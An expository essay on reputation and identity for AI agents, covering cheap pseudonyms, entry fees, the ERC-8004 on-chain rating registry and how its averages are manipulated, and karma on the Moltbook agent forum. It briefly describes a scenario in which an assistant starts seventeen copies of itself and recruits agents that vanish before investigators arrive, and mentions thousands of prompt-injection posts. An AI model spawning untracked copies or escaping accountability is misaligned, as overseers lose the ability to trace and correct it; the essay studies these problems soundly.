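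*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) takes a legal approach and distinguishes thin identity, which connects an AI's action to a responsible human, from thick identity, which picks out the AI agent itself as a lasting unit with coherent goals. It illustrates thick identity with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whichever twin misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If each twin is happy as long as one of them succeeds, punishing only one won't deter either, and Anna may even confess to what Betty did.

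Reputations have the same problem. An operator with a hundred accounts can let one of them cheat and lose its good name while the other ninety-nine keep theirs. The main options for attaching a reputation differ in who bears the blame and in how much past conduct reveals:

| Reputation attached to | Who bears the blame | What a good record says about future conduct |
|---|---|---|
| A running copy | That copy, if it still exists | Little, if copies are short-lived |
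| A model version | All copies, whoever deployed them | How the model tends to behave, until the next update |
| An account | Whoever controls it, until they abandon it | How the account behaved, perhaps with another model |
| The deploying company | The company and all its agents | How the company generally runs its agents |

Blaming the running copy is the most precise choice, but it often comes too late. In a scenario by Arbel and colleagues, an assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and recruits some smaller agents to improve a home network. When investigators arrive three months later, the smaller agents no longer exist.

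A reputation for the model version builds up quickly because all copies contribute to it. But if a thousand companies deploy the same version equally, a company whose agent cheats bears only about a thousandth of the damage to that reputation. Kawakatsu and colleagues found the same weakness in judging by group. Judging by version also treats agents with different instructions alike, although a single added sentence can change how a model plays.

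An account can outlast many model updates, which preserves the value of its past conduct but may also mislead observers. A company is harder to replace than an account and has money to lose. However, Arbel and colleagues argue that holding humans responsible is not enough, because people cannot foresee or monitor everything their agents do.

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends combining these options, so that an agent's identity includes its operator, service address, model version, wallet, permitted tasks and past behaviour. An observer could then see that an account had changed models and give its older ratings less weight. This is a design proposal, and the largest registry in use does not require all of it.

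### When a new name is cheap

Suppose newcomers start with a good reputation and helping costs 1. A donor who meets a good recipient can either help and keep its good reputation, or refuse, lose that reputation and buy a new identity. Refusing is better for the donor whenever a new identity costs less than 1. The benefit b doesn't matter, because the donor has a good reputation at its next encounter either way. Which of the four classic judging rules is used doesn't matter either, since all of them condemn refusing to help a good recipient.

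Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out how much cooperation players can sustain when new names are free. In their model, players meet at random in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other gets −1. After each round, a share α of the players leaves and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but not who is behind it.

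If names are permanent, players can sustain full cooperation by defecting only against those who broke the rules in the previous round. A player who can change names freely, however, can defect and return as a newcomer. If everyone responded to any defection by defecting forever, that would deter all players, but a single mistake would end cooperation.

A more robust solution is for newcomers to "pay their dues". They cooperate with established players, who sometimes defect against them. The average payoff per round is then about

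1 − α / (2 − α)

or 0.95 when α = 0.1, compared with 1 under full cooperation. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does substantially better in a large population with occasional mistakes. Some distrust of newcomers is therefore an unavoidable cost of free names.

Paying dues also requires person-based judging. An established player must be able to defect against a newcomer without losing its good reputation, so observers have to know whom it defected against. Under image scoring, that defection would damage its reputation.

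### Three remedies and their costs

We can calculate the loss from distrusting newcomers in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. Suppose names are free, and an agent counts as a newcomer for one turn as recipient. If donors refuse newcomers with probability r, an agent that takes a new name loses 3r on average, so r must be at least one third to deter renaming. When r is one third, each honest newcomer loses 1 and donors save a third of a unit, a net loss of two thirds per newcomer. On the auction site eBay, as Friedman and Resnick describe it, this distrust might take the form of a seller waiting for a new buyer's cheque to clear.

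An entry fee of 1 would deter renaming just as well, and nothing is lost overall if the money goes back to the players or to charity. But a fee high enough to deter the rich may keep out the poor. Friedman and Resnick give an example with α = 0.1, in which players stay for ten rounds on average and can earn about 10. Rich players care about money only a hundredth as much as poor ones. A player gains 1 by defecting once, and then has a 90% chance of staying in the game and needing a new name. To deter the rich, the fee would have to be about 111, far more than a poor player could hope to earn.

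The remaining remedy is a durable identity. Friedman and Resnick propose "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers, with an intermediary issuing each person only one per community. Using a cryptographic technique called a blind signature, the intermediary can certify an identifier without learning whose it is. This allows full cooperation without excluding the poor or revealing anyone's real identity, but somebody with an undeserved bad reputation cannot start again.

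For software, the intermediary would also have to decide what counts as one agent. If every copy could get its own identifier, operators could create as many identifiers as they liked, so the limit would have to apply to people or companies. Arbel and colleagues propose a legal entity for this purpose, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AIs would run. It would hold its own assets, which it could lose if it misbehaved.

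### ERC-8004: ratings on a blockchain

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for registering and rating AI agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, public ledgers that no single party controls. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) published the first draft in August. According to a guide by Singh (2026), the proposal's authors came from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase. The registries went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026.

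The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing its services. Ratings attach to the number, so they stay with the agent even if its owner edits the file or transfers the agent to someone else. A commenter in the forum thread *ERC-8004* objected that an agent's registered identity does not include its language model, although changing the model can change the agent's behaviour considerably.

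The reputation registry records a number, two optional tags saying what the number measures, and an optional link to further details. It doesn't require evidence of a completed task. QuickNode's *Feedback #1* (2026) shows one of the first ratings on Ethereum, which gave an agent 80 with a comment that doesn't mention anything the agent did: "The way they've standardized agent interactions is going to change the industry."

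An intermediate draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* required clients to have an agent's signed permission to rate it and limited scores to between 0 and 100. According to the draft, fake clients could still inflate ratings. The contracts now in use have neither restriction. Anyone except the agent's owner and authorised operators can submit a rating, and even they can do so from another wallet.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected all registrations and ratings on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026:

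| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
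| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most registered agents were placeholders, and a few reviewers supplied most of the ratings on BNB Smart Chain. It is also unclear how many reviewers were agents, because either a person or a program can operate an ordinary account, and ordinary accounts dominate, according to a reply to the forum post *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*

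Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose first funds came from the same source. Shared funding is indirect evidence of manipulation, because a company could also fund many honest reviewing programs. Among agents that had both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ones raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Still, the flagged reviewers often went through long lists of agents, giving them identical tags and similar scores, which does not look like independent judgment.

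### The price of a good record

The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, and it is easy to manipulate because ratings have almost no upper or lower limit. If an agent has n ratings with mean m, a single further rating of

(n + 1)τ − nm

moves its average to any target τ. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring its average down to zero. Capping ratings at 100 would not help much. The median agent on each chain would still need only one extra top rating to reach an average of 90.

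Distrust of newcomers deters renaming only if a good record takes real effort to build, but on Base an agent's owner can buy a favourable rating for about a quarter of a cent. The median agent there had received about $0.70 through x402, a payment system for software agents, and the mean was $16.74. These are the closest figures to data from an agent marketplace. Xiong and colleagues point out that the median payment total is 259 times the cost of a manipulation, but past payments don't show how much extra income a false rating would bring in.

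Xiong and colleagues recommend using medians, limiting the influence of each funding source, charging more for influential ratings and requiring proof of an interaction. They have not tested these changes. Proof of payment would stop strangers from rating agents they had never used, but an owner could still pay its own agent from another wallet and get most of the money back. A commenter elsewhere in the *ERC-8004* thread suggests making agents put up collateral when they register, with larger deposits for more valuable work. This is a form of entry fee that poorer operators might not be able to afford.

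A buyer can also limit how much it could lose if a rating is wrong. *AgentValve* (2026) points out that a global reputation score sets no such limit, so an automated buyer that relies on it could risk any amount.

The plain average is also action-based in the sense that it ignores the client's reputation. Suppose an agent refuses to work for a known cheat, and the cheat gives it a zero. Anyone can attach a response explaining the refusal, but the average stays the same. The registry lets a buyer filter ratings by reviewer and so ignore clients it distrusts, but the buyer would first need a reliable way to judge the reviewers. The proposal leaves this to outside services.

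### Moltbook: votes on posts

Moltbook is a discussion forum for AI agents that opened in late January 2026 and became part of Meta on 10 March, according to *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026). *Let There Be Claws* (2026) notes that the forum reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes how the forum works. An agent registers with an API key, a code that identifies its software to the site, and can choose whether to link its account to a human operator. Agents vote posts and comments up or down, and each agent has a running reputation score called karma.

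Karma measures how other agents receive an agent's posts, not whether the agent does its work or keeps its promises. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) found a correlation of 0.43 between karma and follower counts and interprets karma as a sign of trust. But this correlation accounts for only about 18% of the variation in follower counts, and popular posts could raise both numbers without anyone trusting the author.

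*Form Without Function* (2026) found that downvotes were nearly absent and that karma had little connection with post quality. A score that hardly ever falls gives an agent little reason to behave well, or to change its name after behaving badly. The archive contains 9,247 posts with prompt injections (text meant to take control of an agent that reads it) and 50,926 with signs of schemes to push up the price of a cryptocurrency before selling it. Their authors probably lost little karma, since downvotes were so rare.

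*Form Without Function* found no evidence that agents enforce norms in other ways, but *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, reports that agents objected in words when others broke a community's norms. Both could be right about karma, since objecting in a comment does not lower anyone's score.

*MoltNet* also found that agents posted more after receiving many upvotes. This is some evidence that social rewards affect what agents do, although the extra posts may be authors answering the replies that a popular post attracts. An increase in posting is also not evidence that agents cooperate more.

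### Effects on cooperation

None of these studies measures whether reputation makes agents more cooperative. Xiong and colleagues leave the consequences of manipulated scores, including financial losses, to future research. The registry's records would be a poor measure of cooperation, because few ratings come with evidence that a job took place and clients who get bad service may not leave a rating.

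A marketplace could test the effect directly by showing buyers the ratings of only a randomly chosen half of its agents. If it told each agent whether its ratings were visible and checked the quality of the work independently, it could see whether the agents with visible ratings did better work. ALIGN similarly compared sellers with and without reviews in a simulated market, but those sellers had no real money at stake and could not come back under a new name.
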